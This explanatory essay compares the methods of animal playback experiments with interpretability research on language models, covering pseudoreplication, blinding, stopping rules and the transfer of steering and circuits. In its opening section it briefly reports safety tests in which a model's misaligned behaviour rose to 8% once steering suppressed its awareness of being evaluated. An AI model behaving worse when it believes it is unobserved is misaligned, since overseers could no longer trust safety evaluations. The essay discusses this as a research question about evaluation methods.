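Experimenters should not expect steered activations to match natural ones exactly. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved under fairly general assumptions that almost surely no prompt reproduces a steered activation exactly. They also searched for matching prompts in three language models and found none. The theorem alone is not a strong objection to steering, because prompts can produce only a countable set of separate points in activation space, and even a tiny random change to a natural activation would almost certainly miss them all. The difference between steered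 and natural activations matters for an interpretation only if it affects later layers.

The comparison with prompts is important in safety testing. Mishra and colleagues cite tests in which Claude 4.5 gave almost no unsafe responses until researchers used steering to suppress its awareness of being evaluated. In one trial, the rate of misaligned behaviour then reached 8%. The model may behave worse when it does not detect a test, or the steering may have disrupted something else. Researchers could check by writing tests realistic enough that the unsteered model does not detect them, and seeing whether unsafe behaviour rises by a similar amount.

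## Counting independent stimuli, subjects and models

Even a clean recording played at the right volume is only one example of its kind. In *Playback experiments*, McGregor (2000) uses an imaginary study of fiddler crabs to explain why this is a problem. Ten male crabs each watch two videos, one of a male waving its claw and one of the same male resting. The researcher compares the ten pairs of responses and finds a significant difference.

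The statistics are correct if the claim is that crabs respond differently to these two videos. But the researcher probably wants to make a claim about waving in general, and for that the sample is one example of waving and one of resting. The waving video might also be brighter. Showing the pair to another hundred crabs would measure the difference in response more precisely, but brightness could still explain it.

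In McGregor's better design, 30 crabs watch five videos of different males waving and five of different males resting, with three crabs to each video. Brightness now varies within each set of videos, so it is less likely to differ consistently between the two sets. An animated crab that waves in one version and rests in the other would also remove most accidental differences, but there would still be only one example of waving and one of resting. The researcher would have to argue that waving was the only difference that mattered, because the statistical test could not show it.

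### Six flaws in a warbler experiment

Kroodsma's *Design of Song Playback Experiments* (1986) describes an invented experiment that combines designs from several real publications. Male blue-winged warblers sing two types of song. Type I sounds much the same everywhere, while Type II varies from place to place. The imaginary researcher wants to know whether males in Amherst, Massachusetts, distinguish local songs from songs from Millbrook, New York.

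The researcher records one song of each type in Amherst and one of each type in Millbrook. Two loudspeakers 20 metres apart play the Amherst and Millbrook versions alternately, while the researcher calls out the bird's position to an assistant. Ten male warblers hear Type II songs in May, until 20 playbacks show a significant preference (p = 0.05). The same males then hear Type I songs in another 20 playbacks and show no significant preference (p = 0.50). The researcher concludes that the warblers recognise dialects only in Type II songs.

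Kroodsma finds six flaws.

1. The person judging the bird's position knows the hypothesis and which result would be easier to publish. Somebody who does not know the hypothesis should call out the positions.
2. One recording represents each type of song in each place. It may be unusually weak or strong, and one of the ten males even hears his own song. Ideally, every playback would use a different recording from a male that is not a neighbour.
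3. The experiment compares only two places. Amherst songs might be attractive to warblers everywhere, so the researcher should at least repeat the test in Millbrook and see whether the preference reverses.
4. Twenty playbacks to ten birds give a sample of ten, not 20.
5. The birds hear Type II songs first and Type I songs later. They may have lost interest as the season went on, or become used to the playbacks.
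6. The researcher keeps adding playbacks until the result is significant, when the sample size should have been set at the start or by a valid statistical rule.

The sixth flaw matters even in an otherwise sound study. If there is no real difference, a researcher who tests after each of five equal batches of data and stops at the first p below 0.05 has about a 14% chance of a false positive.

The researcher would also need to test the difference between the two preferences directly, because a significant result for one song and a non-significant result for the other do not show that the birds treat the songs differently.

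### How misleading one exemplar can be

Suppose a researcher compares two classes of call that have the same average effect. Responses to different exemplars of a class vary with a standard deviation of $\sigma_e = 1$, and responses to the same exemplar vary from trial to trial with a standard deviation of $\sigma_t = 2$. With $m$ exemplars and $n$ trials per class, the standard error of the difference between the classes is

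$$SE = \sqrt{2\left(\frac{\sigma_e^2}{m} + \frac{\sigma_t^2}{n}\right)}$$

With one exemplar and 20 trials per class, this is $\sqrt{2(1 + 4/20)} \approx 1.55$. But a researcher who treats the trials as independent counts only the variation between trials and calculates $\sqrt{2 \times 4/20} \approx 0.63$. Any difference above about 1.24 then counts as significant, and chance produces one that large 42% of the time. The table compares this design with others, using a test that should give false positives 5% of the time.

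| Exemplars per class | Trials per class | Calculated standard error | True standard error | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.63 | 1.55 | 42% |
| 5 | 20 | 0.70 | 0.89 | 13% |
| 20 | 20 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 5% |
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.09 | 1.42 | 90% |

The last row is the most relevant to AI, where trials cost almost nothing. Adding trials makes the calculated error tiny but hardly reduces the true error, because it cannot reduce the variation between exemplars.

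Kroodsma suggested four or five recordings as a minimum for 20 playbacks. With five, the researcher can correct the analysis by averaging the responses to each recording and treating the five averages as the sample. This correction is impossible with one recording, which gives no information about how much recordings vary.

### The dispute among ethologists

The term pseudoreplication came from ecology. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, found the problem in 27% of 176 experimental studies. When Kroodsma criticised playback experiments for pseudoreplication in 1989, Clive Catchpole and William Searcy published replies, and Kroodsma answered with *Inappropriate experimental designs impede progress in bioacoustic research* (1989). They disagreed about how serious the problem was. By 1992 all three had co-written a consensus statement with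 14 other researchers, *Design of Playback Experiments* (McGregor, Catchpole and colleagues, 1992).

*The Response of Male and Female Song Sparrows to Geographic Variation* (Searcy, Nowicki and Hughes, 1997) later summarised the consensus that pseudoreplication weakens confidence in a result and that researchers should avoid it. The team played songs from Pennsylvania and New York to 18 female song sparrows from Pennsylvania. To avoid pseudoreplication, they made nine pairs of tapes with different songs, played each pair to two females, and used the average response to each tape in the analysis. The sample size was therefore nine rather than 18. The females still responded significantly more to local songs.

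Searcy and colleagues conclude only that sparrows at their site prefer local songs to songs from one place in New York. They would need recordings from many foreign sites to generalize about foreign songs, and birds from many sites to generalize about song sparrows.

An earlier experiment on females from the same area had used four songs from each state, and they responded only 1.36 times as strongly to local songs as to foreign ones. With new songs, the ratio was about 4.8 in both later experiments on females. An unlucky choice of songs could explain the difference, but the team thought this unlikely with four songs of each kind, and had no satisfactory explanation.

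The consensus changed practice slowly. According to Deecke, *Pseudoreplication in playback experiments, revisited a decade later* (Kroodsma, Byers and colleagues, 2001) found that 75% of the studies it surveyed on land animals had not truly replicated their treatments. Deecke found the same flaw in 25 of 42 marine mammal studies. Most of the other 17 avoided it because of what they tested. For example, testing whether a seal recognises her own pup requires a different recording for every mother. Some researchers still use very few recordings, and a 2023 vervet study used two.

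Parker, Greig and colleagues (2018), in *Subspecies status and methods explain strength of response to local versus foreign song*, tested whether pseudoreplication had made results less reliable. They combined 57 studies in which territorial songbirds heard local and foreign songs. Results varied significantly more among studies with at most one recording for every four trials than among studies without pseudoreplication. Results were not detectably more variable among studies with milder pseudoreplication.

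These results give some support to both sides of the 1989 dispute. Individual studies with few recordings were unreliable, as Kroodsma had argued. But birds responded more strongly to local song whether or not Parker and colleagues corrected for pseudoreplication, so the field's main finding held. Unlucky choices of recording probably raised some results and lowered others, and these errors partly cancelled out over many studies.

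That kind of cancellation depends on researchers choosing different stimuli. In interpretability, several teams have tested their methods on GPT-2 with the same sentences about Mary and John. If that task is unusual in some way, further studies of it will repeat the error.

### Birdsong performance and the limits of blinding

A later disagreement concerned trills, in which a bird repeats a note rapidly. Birds that sing faster trills tend to cover a narrower range of frequencies, and some researchers think listeners judge a singer by how close it comes to the limit of this trade-off. In *Birdsong performance studies* (2017), Kroodsma disputed the evidence for this, including a 2006 experiment that played banded wrens fast and slow versions of a trill from two loudspeakers. Most wrens approached the fast version first, but they then spent less time near it if it also covered a wide range of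 frequencies.

Vehrencamp, de Kort and Illes defended their work in *Response to Kroodsma's critique of banded wren song performance research*. They rejected the charge of pseudoreplication because they had made each bird's stimuli from a different original song. They also argued that the correction Kroodsma wanted for the number of statistical tests was too harsh and would have combined tests of separate questions.

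Their answer on blinding was less complete. Nobody had told the observers which loudspeaker played which version, but Vehrencamp and colleagues conceded that a sharp listener might have heard the difference. A second experiment, published in 2009, blinded the observers better because it changed only the range of frequencies, a difference they could not hear. The wrens again kept their distance from the high-performance trills while continuing to sing.

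The other disagreement was about what the wrens' behaviour meant. A wren that approaches a loudspeaker and then retreats might be intimidated or might have lost interest. Vehrencamp and colleagues point out that the birds kept singing after they retreated, which suggests continued interest. More recordings would not have settled this, because every recording could produce the same ambiguous behaviour.

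### Similar effects with different p-values

Replication can also appear to fail when two experiments produce similar results. *How Subtle Protocol Choices Can Affect Biological Conclusions* (Salis, Lena and Lengagne, 2021) describes how two researchers from the same laboratory had the same idea by chance and learned of each other's work too late. Both wanted to know whether great tits in France respond to the mobbing calls of black-capped chickadees, a North American species, and whether reversing the order of the notes matters. Mobbing calls gather birds to harass a predator.

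The table shows results for scanning, in which a bird turns its head to look around. The effect size, Cliff's d, is the probability that a random bird from the first group scans more than a random bird from the second, minus the probability that it scans less. It ranges from −1 to 1. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Salis and colleagues | The other team |
|---|---|---|
| Natural and reversed chickadee calls | 0.16 (−0.20 to 0.48), p = 0.48 | 0.27 (−0.09 to 0.58), p = 0.06 |
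| Reversed calls and background noise | 0.73 (0.43 to 0.89), p < 0.001 | 0.21 (−0.15 to 0.52), p = 0.35 |

In the first row, the effect sizes are close and the intervals overlap almost entirely, so the two experiments do not contradict each other, even though one p-value suggests that order does not matter and the other that it might. Their agreement is not very strong, since each result is compatible with no effect or with a fairly large one.

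The effects in the second row differ more. Salis and colleagues suggest this is because they tested foraging birds, while the other team tested birds at their nest boxes, where they may be more watchful whatever they hear. The observers in the later experiment also wore headphones playing music so they could not tell which call was playing, whereas the other team's main observer could hear the calls. Salis and colleagues take the similar effects of reversing the calls as a sign that this did not bias the earlier results, but the intervals are too wide to rule out a moderate bias.

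### Prompts, templates, seeds and models

A language model run without random sampling gives essentially the same output for the same prompt, so repeating a run adds no information. Researchers usually vary the prompt instead, often by filling in a template such as "The capital of [country] is". Two hundred countries give 200 prompts but only one exemplar of how to ask about capitals. An activation that seems to represent the country might instead depend on the word "capital" or on the length of the sentence.

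Other exemplars are easier to overlook. A sparse autoencoder starts from random numbers set by a seed, and a different seed may lead to a different dictionary of features. Probes and searches for a direction can also depend on their seeds. The language model itself is the result of one training run, and another run on the same data might have produced a model that solves the same task differently.

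The unit that researchers must repeat depends on the claim.

| Claim | What researchers must repeat | What does not help |
|---|---|---|
| This patch changes the answer to this prompt | Nothing | Running it again |
| This activation carries the country when the model answers questions about capitals | Countries and wordings | More countries in one template |
| This feature does not depend on one autoencoder's starting values | Autoencoders with different seeds | More prompts for one autoencoder |
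| Models trained in this way develop this mechanism | Training runs of the model | More autoencoders for one model |
| Language models in general have this mechanism | Models with different designs and training data | More seeds for one model |

Studying a single model can be valid. If the claim is about Llama 3.1, that model is the whole population, and the researcher needs to sample only its inputs. As McGregor notes, there is a limit to how far any experiment's results generalise, and the researcher can choose that limit.

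In patching, the same prompt usually receives both the real patch and the control, so differences that affect both runs equally cancel out. The important variation is then in the size of the effect between templates. Suppose a researcher tests 100 prompts in each of five templates, and the average normalised effects are 0.75, 0.70, 0.65, 0.10 and 0.05, for an overall average of 0.45. If the effects within each template have a standard deviation of 0.2, treating all 500 prompts as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.42 to 0.48. Treating the five templates as the sample gives an interval of about 0.02 to 0.88.

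The second interval is the right one for a claim about wordings in general. The five separate figures are even more useful, because they show the patch works well in three templates and hardly at all in two. The researcher could then look for what those two have in common.

### How much interpretability findings vary

The random seed can greatly change which features a sparse autoencoder learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders that differed only in their seeds. For one part of Llama 3 8B, with dictionaries of about 131,000 features, only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. Some older autoencoder designs shared more features across seeds than newer ones.

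Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) were more optimistic in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. With suitable design choices, matched features from different training runs had an average similarity of 0.80, where 1 would mean identical directions. The two results can be reconciled, because many individual features can lack a close match even when the average is high. Anyone making a claim about one feature should therefore check whether that feature reappears in other training runs, whatever the average for its dictionary.

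A feature that appears under only one seed may still be useful for steering, since its direction has whatever effect the experiment measured. But it is doubtful that the network itself uses the feature as a unit. Finding the feature under several seeds would not prove that the network does. Autoencoders can find features for particular words even in networks with random weights, and several autoencoders might find the same ones because they were trained on the same text.

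The choice of prompts can change the results too. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) studied an automated method for finding circuits, the sets of connected components that seem to carry out a task. They drew new samples of prompts, paraphrased them and changed the method's settings. The structure of the circuits varied considerably, so a circuit diagram from one run may include connections that would be missing with another sample of prompts. Méloux and colleagues recommend reporting how stable a circuit is along with the circuit.

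Results can also depend on the model and task. Liu and Chen planted pathways that made only the combination of units unnatural. Limiting later units to their natural ranges detected these pathways very well in some cases and worse than guessing in others. A team that tested only one model on one task could have reported either result.

### Blind scoring and stopping rules for AI experiments

A judge who decides whether emails sound formal should not know which ones the researcher steered. Mixing steered and unsteered emails in random order is easy, but strong steering can leave signs, such as repeated phrases, that identify the steered ones, just as an observer can hear which song is playing. Kroodsma's remedy for warbler songs that sound obviously different was to use an observer who did not know the hypothesis. The same remedy works for emails, because the judge can rate several qualities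 of each one without learning which quality the feature is supposed to control.

If the judge is a language model, its instructions should leave out the feature's label and the expected result. A judge that reads "this text was steered towards formality" may rate ordinary prose as formal. The researcher can check for this by attaching the same sentence to unsteered emails and seeing whether the ratings rise.

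Stopping rules need more attention in AI research than in fieldwork because running another batch of prompts takes minutes and readers can't detect it from the published result. The same is true of trying other layers, steering strengths or seeds until one works. Researchers can explore freely on one set of prompts if they then fix the layer, steering strength, measure and number of templates, and run the final test once on new templates. They should also report how many settings they tried, since the best result from 50 seeds is a poor guide to what a typical seed would give.

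## Scoring the response and repeating the test in other contexts

Even with blind observers and plenty of recordings, an experiment fails if the researcher measures the wrong behaviour. A female fish that spends most of a trial beside a video of one male may prefer that male, or she may be avoiding the screen at the other end of the tank. McGregor recommends measures closer to the behaviour of interest. Female Siamese fighting fish develop vertical bars when they are ready to mate, so the time a female spends near a male while showing the bars is better evidence of choice than the total time she spends near him.

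### Choosing the measure in advance

Researchers should have a reason for each measure before they start. If they record ten independent behaviours and test each at the 5% level, they have a 40% chance of at least one false positive. Comparison with earlier work can be a good enough reason, even if the earlier measure was imperfect.

Combining several measures into an index doesn't solve the problem if the researcher makes up the weights. McGregor's example is an "aggression index" equal to twice the time spent fighting minus 0.75 times the time spent feeding. Suppose a bird fights for 10 seconds and feeds for 20 after song A, and fights for 14 seconds and feeds for 40 after song B. The index is 5 for A and −2 for B, so A seems to provoke more aggression. If the weight on feeding were 0.25, the scores would be 15 and 18, and B would seem to provoke more. McGregor prefers principal components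 analysis, which takes the weights from how the measures vary together in the data.

Steering experiments need the same care. In *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026) gave language models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer, such as an appeal to the opinion of a Stanford professor. Models often follow such hints without saying so, and the team tried to steer them into mentioning the hints. But steering can also remove mentions. If 30 of 100 answers gain a mention and 28 lose one, steering has mostly just disturbed the model, although the gains alone would look impressive. Nguyen and colleagues therefore subtracted losses from gains. In several of their tests, large gains came with similarly large losses.

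### Three readings of a null result

When two stimuli draw the same response, McGregor sees three possible explanations.

- The measure is insensitive. In a patching experiment, the model might still answer "Berlin" even though the probability of "Paris" has risen from 1% to 40%. A pilot experiment can show whether the measure detects differences that matter.
- The response is at a ceiling or a floor. A male defending a territory may attack any intruder as hard as he can, even if he notices that one is larger than another. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar limit in the model Qwen2.5-7B, whose stated confidence was already 15–20% higher than that of two other models. This left less room for steering to raise it.
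- The receiver does not detect the difference. In a video experiment, it might still detect the same difference in real life.

Results from Gemma-3 4B, the smallest model that Nguyen and colleagues tested, illustrate how to choose between these explanations. On one set of questions, the model mentioned the hint in 52% of its answers without steering and 51% with it. The first two explanations are unlikely because the rate could have moved in either direction and the same scoring detected changes in a larger model. The small model's later layers may not respond to the vector. But the vector might have worked at another layer, since the team chose the steering layer using probes that were only modestly better than chance on these questions.

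### Vervet playbacks at Samara

The vervets that Cheney and Seyfarth tested at Amboseli sometimes responded as if to the wrong predator or didn't respond at all, and the response was even weaker when researchers repeated the experiment elsewhere. In 2011 and 2012, Ducheminsky played alarm calls to two groups at the Samara reserve in South Africa and recorded how the monkeys responded to natural alarms. As at Amboseli, an escape counted as appropriate if it suited the predator and the monkey's position.

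| First response | Natural alarms | Playbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate escape | 17 | 22 |
| Inappropriate escape | 15 | 18 |
| Looked towards the caller or loudspeaker | 65 | 94 |
| No visible response | 39 | 20 |
| Total | 136 | 154 |

The escape counts were the same over the full ten seconds after each playback: 22 appropriate, 18 inappropriate and 114 with no escape. The monkeys never scanned specifically for the right kind of predator, for example by searching the sky after an eagle alarm. Natural alarms drew similar responses, so poor recordings probably don't explain the result.

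The two experiments differed in several ways.

| | Amboseli | Samara |
|---|---|---|
| Group size | About two dozen | 35 to 70 |
| Distance from loudspeaker | About 15 metres | 32 metres on average |
| Monkeys | At least five near the loudspeaker | 2.4 scored per trial on average |
| Alarms played | Leopard, eagle and snake | Land predator and aerial predator |
| Unit of scoring | A trial in which at least one monkey responded | Each monkey's response |

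In *Responses of vervet monkeys in large troops*, Ducheminsky, Henzi and Barrett (2014) suggest that larger groups and greater distances explain the low rate of escape. Large groups may produce more false alarms, which would make it worthwhile to look before running. A distant call also suggests that the predator is far away, and monkeys that are spread out have fewer neighbours to copy.

Some evidence from Samara supports this. Monkeys were more likely to escape when the call came from nearby. In one trial, nine monkeys happened to be together, and all responded at once in the way textbooks describe. But nearby calls are also louder, and nobody varied group size. Comparing one population that lives in large groups with one that lives in small groups gives a sample of only one population for each group size. Ducheminsky proposes testing the smaller groups that live away from the river at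 Samara.

The difference in scoring may matter as much. At Samara, 14% of responses were appropriate escapes. If each of five monkeys independently had a 14% chance of escaping appropriately, at least one would do so in 54% of trials. At Amboseli, monkeys on the ground made the appropriate escape in 14 of 33 trials with leopard or eagle alarms, or 42%. The overall rates of appropriate escape may therefore not have differed much.

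The same calculation gives 46% for inappropriate escapes at Samara, whereas at Amboseli monkeys on the ground made the wrong escape in only 4 of those 33 trials. So the main difference between the sites is how well the escape matched the call. Ducheminsky acknowledges that group size and distance do not explain this. One possible reason is that the Samara experiment left out snake alarms, which had produced the clearest result at Amboseli. The sample was also small, so the experiment could have missed a moderate tendency to choose the right escape. Of the 40 escapes at Samara, 55% were appropriate, with a 95% confidence interval of about 40% to 70% even if every escape is treated as independent.

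The listener's age also affects the response. Dubreuil, Barrett and colleagues (2023), in *Age differences in the responses of vervet monkeys*, later played land-predator alarms at Samara. Monkeys under two years old made strong evasive responses, whatever the caller's age or sex. Adults were as likely to become more watchful as to escape. An average over all ages would therefore depend on how many young monkeys were filmed.

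### The same bark during a fight

Male vervets in South Africa bark both at land predators and during fights between groups. In *Context-dependent alarm responses in wild vervet monkeys*, Deshpande, van de Waal and Zuberbühler (2023) used this overlap to test whether listeners take the situation into account. Eight adult females each heard the same recording twice, once during an aggressive encounter with another group and once when there had been no encounter for at least two hours. During encounters, the team tested only females at least 30 metres from the fighting and taking no part in it.

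During encounters, the females spent less time looking towards the loudspeaker (p = 0.03) and scanning their surroundings (p = 0.04). They may have assumed that the bark was part of the fight, they may have been distracted, or the noise of the encounter may have masked the call. The statistics need some caution because the methods section describes these tests as one-tailed, while the results section calls them two-tailed. If they were one-tailed, the two-tailed p-values would be about 0.06 and 0.08.

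The article also gives conflicting accounts of the startle responses. According to the results section, fewer females startled during encounters, but the next sentence places all the startles in the encounter trials. That sentence probably swaps the two conditions, because the discussion places all the startles in the other trials. Either way, four females startled in one condition and none in the other. An exact test of that difference gives p = 0.125, although the article reports 0.04. Deshpande and colleagues call this result only suggestive.

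The experiment used two recordings from one male, a bark at a predator and a bark from an encounter. Each female heard the same recording in both situations, so the choice of recording can't explain why her responses differed. But using only two recordings limits how far the result applies to other barks. The females responded similarly to both barks, but only four heard each one, so the experiment is also weak evidence on whether vervets can hear the difference between the two kinds.

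No female ran for a tree or bush in either situation. Because of this floor effect, measuring only escapes would have shown no influence of context. Deshpande and colleagues mention that leopards were a regular threat to the Amboseli monkeys but less of a threat at their own site, which might explain why escapes were rarer there.

Relying on context can be dangerous. During an earlier encounter between monkey groups, Deshpande saw a jackal stalking a monkey that was not taking part. Monkeys at the front gave alarm calls at the jackal, but those further back hardly reacted. The stalked monkey noticed the jackal at the last moment and escaped up a tree.

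### What remains of the original result

The alarm calls clearly affect listeners. At Samara, the monkeys escaped or looked towards the loudspeaker in 87% of responses to alarm calls, and startled in 77%. When they heard control sounds, including vervet grunts and the barks of other species, they looked in 36% of cases and never startled. Loudness might explain part of the difference.

The later studies do not support the textbook rule that each call triggers its own escape response. They also do not show that the Amboseli monkeys lacked the responses that Cheney and Seyfarth recorded, because the monkeys, distances, predators and scoring all differed. The evidence suggests that a vervet alarm makes listeners more alert, and that what they do next depends on their age, their distance from the caller and what else is happening.

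### Steering on new questions and models

The AI equivalent of moving from Amboseli to Samara is trying the same vector on other prompts, tasks or models. Nguyen and colleagues ask separately whether steering works at all in a new setting and whether a vector made elsewhere works as well in that setting as one made there.

Steering reliably increased mentions of the hint only in the largest model tested, Gemma-3 12B. With the Stanford hint, the net increase was 26 percentage points on one set of questions, 10 on another and 6 on a third. Where steering worked, the choice of questions and hints used to make the vector made little difference. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors made from two sets of questions had almost no effect on those sets, yet increased mentions on a third. A researcher who tested these vectors only on the questions used to make them would have wrongly concluded that they did nothing.

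*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* reports another successful transfer. Vectors made only from mathematics problems shifted models' stated confidence on three sets of general questions, always in the intended direction.

Transfer to other models is less reliable. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) re-examined DoLa, a method that tries to make answers more factual by comparing a model's final predictions with those read from an earlier layer. On a test of truthfulness, DoLa raised the accuracy of the first 7-billion-parameter Llama model from 26% to 32%. It made no difference to Llama 3 8B, and it lowered the accuracy of Qwen 2 72B from 44% to 39%. Of the nine models beyond the original Llama, only Pythia clearly improved.

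Part of the original success also came from a scoring error. On another measure from the same test, the first Llama model's score had appeared to rise from 0.41 to 0.64. After Da Silva and colleagues corrected a missing step in the calculation, the score rose only to 0.52.

The team also tested two patching-based methods on up to 36 models. Both methods condense examples of a task into a single vector. The results varied widely, and many models did not improve. All these models are open and have at most 72 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about today's leading models.

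### Patching on new versions of a task

Patching can carry over well between closely related prompts. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), a model had to follow abstract patterns such as ABA and ABB. With one example in the prompt, its accuracy was 17% on ABA and 57% on ABB. Patching in selected activations from a prompt with ten examples raised its accuracy to 88% and 93%. The two prompts followed the same rule and shared an example, so this was a fairly small change of context.

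Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) made larger changes in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote several versions of each of four tasks, varying the wording, difficulty or subject matter, and found a circuit for each version. Then they kept one version's circuit, replaced the rest of the network's activity with activations from a different prompt, and measured how much of the model's usual preference for the right answer remained. The table shows whether each circuit also worked on the other version in the pair.

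| Task | Both circuits transfer | Only one transfers | Neither transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences about Mary and John | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Saying which object is in a box | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the pairs transferred in both directions, though complete failure was rare. One circuit for naming the first object in a list preserved 93% of the model's preference on that task, but only 27% when the question was about the eighth object.

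Mixing the versions can hide such differences. Rai and colleagues found one circuit for a mixture of addition and box questions in Llama 3.1 8B. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, where 1 means the circuit matches the full model. Yet the circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on boxes, and the one found on boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. The mixed circuit had combined parts of both. A high average over many prompts is therefore not evidence that the model handles them all in the same way.

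Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, draw a more pessimistic conclusion. In GPT-2, sentences that tested the same rule of grammar used circuits with almost no overlap when they came from different groups of templates. In one case, the team patched a circuit that should have encouraged plural verbs, but with a different sentence it encouraged singular ones. Wu and colleagues argue that researchers may never find a complete circuit for a task, because it can be worded in countless ways. That may be true of some tasks, but the repeated sequences transferred in every pair that Rai and colleagues tested, so researchers have to measure how far a circuit carries over for each task.

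### Stating what the experiment estimates

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, argue that many of these failures are predictable, because researchers often make a claim about one quantity and measure another. They want each claim to state its estimand, which is the exact quantity the experiment is meant to estimate. For steering, it could be

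$$\tau = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\big[M(h(x) + \alpha v) - M(h(x))\big]$$

where $x$ is a prompt drawn from a population $P$, $h(x)$ is its activation at the chosen layer, $v$ is the vector, $\alpha$ is the strength and $M$ is the average score of the outputs. A different population, measure, layer or strength gives a different estimand.

The vervet studies also estimated different quantities. The Amboseli figures are shares of trials and the Samara figures are shares of individual responses, so both results can be correct.

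A claim should also state its intervention class, meaning the kinds of change it covers. Evidence from adding a vector, for example, does not automatically apply to removing a component. Finally, the claim should state its equivalence class, the set of explanations that the evidence can't distinguish. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), seven kinds of training prompt produced vectors that pointed in different directions but steered the same behaviours about equally well. One such vector's success therefore doesn't show that it is the model's own representation of the behaviour.

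Joshi and colleagues also distinguish three levels of evidence, using a model's refusal of harmful requests as an example. A probe can show that an activation correlates with refusal. An intervention can show that changing the activation alters how often the model refuses the prompts tested. A counterfactual claim concerns a single case, such as whether the model would have refused a certain request if the activation had been different. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, about half could be read as claiming a higher level of evidence than they had. The study classified claims partly by verbs such as "encodes", which some researchers use loosely, so the figure measures ambiguous wording more than false findings.

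The counterfactual level is easier to reach in a network than in an animal. A researcher can rerun the same prompt with one activation changed, but a monkey that has already heard a call may respond differently the second time. Other components of the network may compensate for the changed activation, so the result depends on what the researcher holds fixed.

Some interpretability researchers prefer a more pragmatic approach, choosing a useful task and judging a method by whether it succeeds. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is evidence about the real goal only if it rules out explanations that would work on the test task but fail on the real goal. The pragmatic approach is therefore risky for a safety measure that has to work on requests nobody has tried.

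Researchers can define precisely which effect they are estimating and still not know where else it will hold, which Joshi and colleagues list as an open problem. Braun found a partial predictor in tests of 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B. Steering was more reliable when the pairs of examples used to make the vector differed in similar directions. Nguyen and colleagues found no relationship between probe accuracy and the effect of steering across four kinds of hint.

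## Telling what a signal means from what it makes the receiver do

A vervet that climbs a tree after a leopard alarm may have learned from the call that a leopard is near. But the call could instead work as an instruction to climb, or it could frighten the monkey, which then heads for the nearest safe place. All three explanations predict the same first reaction, so measuring that reaction better can't show which is right. Some researchers have therefore studied how a call changes the way a listener responds to whatever comes next.

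### Habituation to calls with similar meanings

In an experiment published in 1988, Cheney and Seyfarth tested whether vervets compare calls by meaning and not just by sound, as people do with words. Their 1996 paper, *Function and Intention in the Calls of Non-Human Primates*, explains the experiment using the words "treachery" and "deceit", which sound different but mean similar things, and "treachery" and "lechery", which sound similar but mean different things.

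The experiment relied on habituation, the gradual loss of response to a repeated stimulus. The researchers repeatedly played one monkey's call to a vervet, with nothing nearby to warrant it, until she stopped responding. Then they played a different call from the same monkey. If the listener treated the two calls as equivalent, she should have ignored the second one too.

Female vervets often give a long trill, the "wrr", when another group encroaches on their range, and a different-sounding chutter if the encounter turns aggressive. Listeners that had habituated to one female's wrr also responded weakly to her chutter, but those that had habituated to one monkey's leopard alarm responded strongly to that monkey's eagle alarm.

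The two predator alarms are less informative because they differ in both sound and meaning, so a monkey that compared only sounds would also have responded to the eagle alarm. Sound can't easily explain why habituation carried over from the wrr to the chutter. But those two calls probably also lead to similar behaviour, so the listener may have linked them through what she does or feels when she hears them, rather than through the idea of another group.

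A pair of calls that sound similar but mean different things would complete the design. Vervets chutter at snakes and during fights, and Price and colleagues found that the two kinds of chutter overlap acoustically. Researchers could habituate a monkey to a chutter from a fight and then play it a very similar one from an encounter with a snake.

### Alarm calls followed by the predator's own sound

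Diana monkeys live in the Taï forest of Ivory Coast, where leopards and crowned eagles hunt them. When the females in a group hear a leopard growl, they give many alarm calls. If the growl comes again from the same place, they hardly respond. Presumably the first calls have already warned both the group and the leopard, and more calling could attract other predators. So a weak response to a growl can be a sign that the monkeys already knew about the leopard.

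Zuberbühler, Cheney and Seyfarth used a prime-and-probe test in *Conceptual semantics in a non-human primate* (1999). They played one sound (the prime), waited five minutes, and played another (the probe). Some pairs matched in both sound and meaning, such as two leopard growls. Others matched only in meaning, such as a male Diana monkey's leopard alarm followed by a growl. After the male's leopard alarm, the monkeys no longer responded to the growl.

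A year later, Zuberbühler repeated the test in *Interspecies semantic communication in two forest primates*, using the alarm calls of Campbell's monkeys, which often travel with Diana monkeys. He hid a loudspeaker about 50 metres from each group of Diana monkeys and counted the females' alarm calls.

| Prime: Campbell's alarm for | Probe | Groups | Diana alarm calls after the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
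| Eagle | Eagle shrieks | 12 | Few |
| Leopard | Eagle shrieks | 7 | Many |
| Leopard | Leopard growls | 11 | Few |
| Eagle | Leopard growls | 12 | Many |

The four conditions rule out the possibility that the monkeys were just tired of alarms, because an eagle alarm reduced their response to an eagle but not to a leopard. The conditions also rule out sound matching, since a Campbell's monkey's call sounds nothing like an eagle.

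The differences were clear but not overwhelming. The test statistics imply that if we picked one group from each condition at random, the group that heard the mismatched prime would have called more to eagle shrieks about 75% of the time and to leopard growls about 80% of the time. Zuberbühler used one-tailed tests, which is defensible because the hypothesis predicted the direction of the difference. With a two-tailed test, the eagle result would have a p-value of about 0.08, while the leopard result would remain significant.

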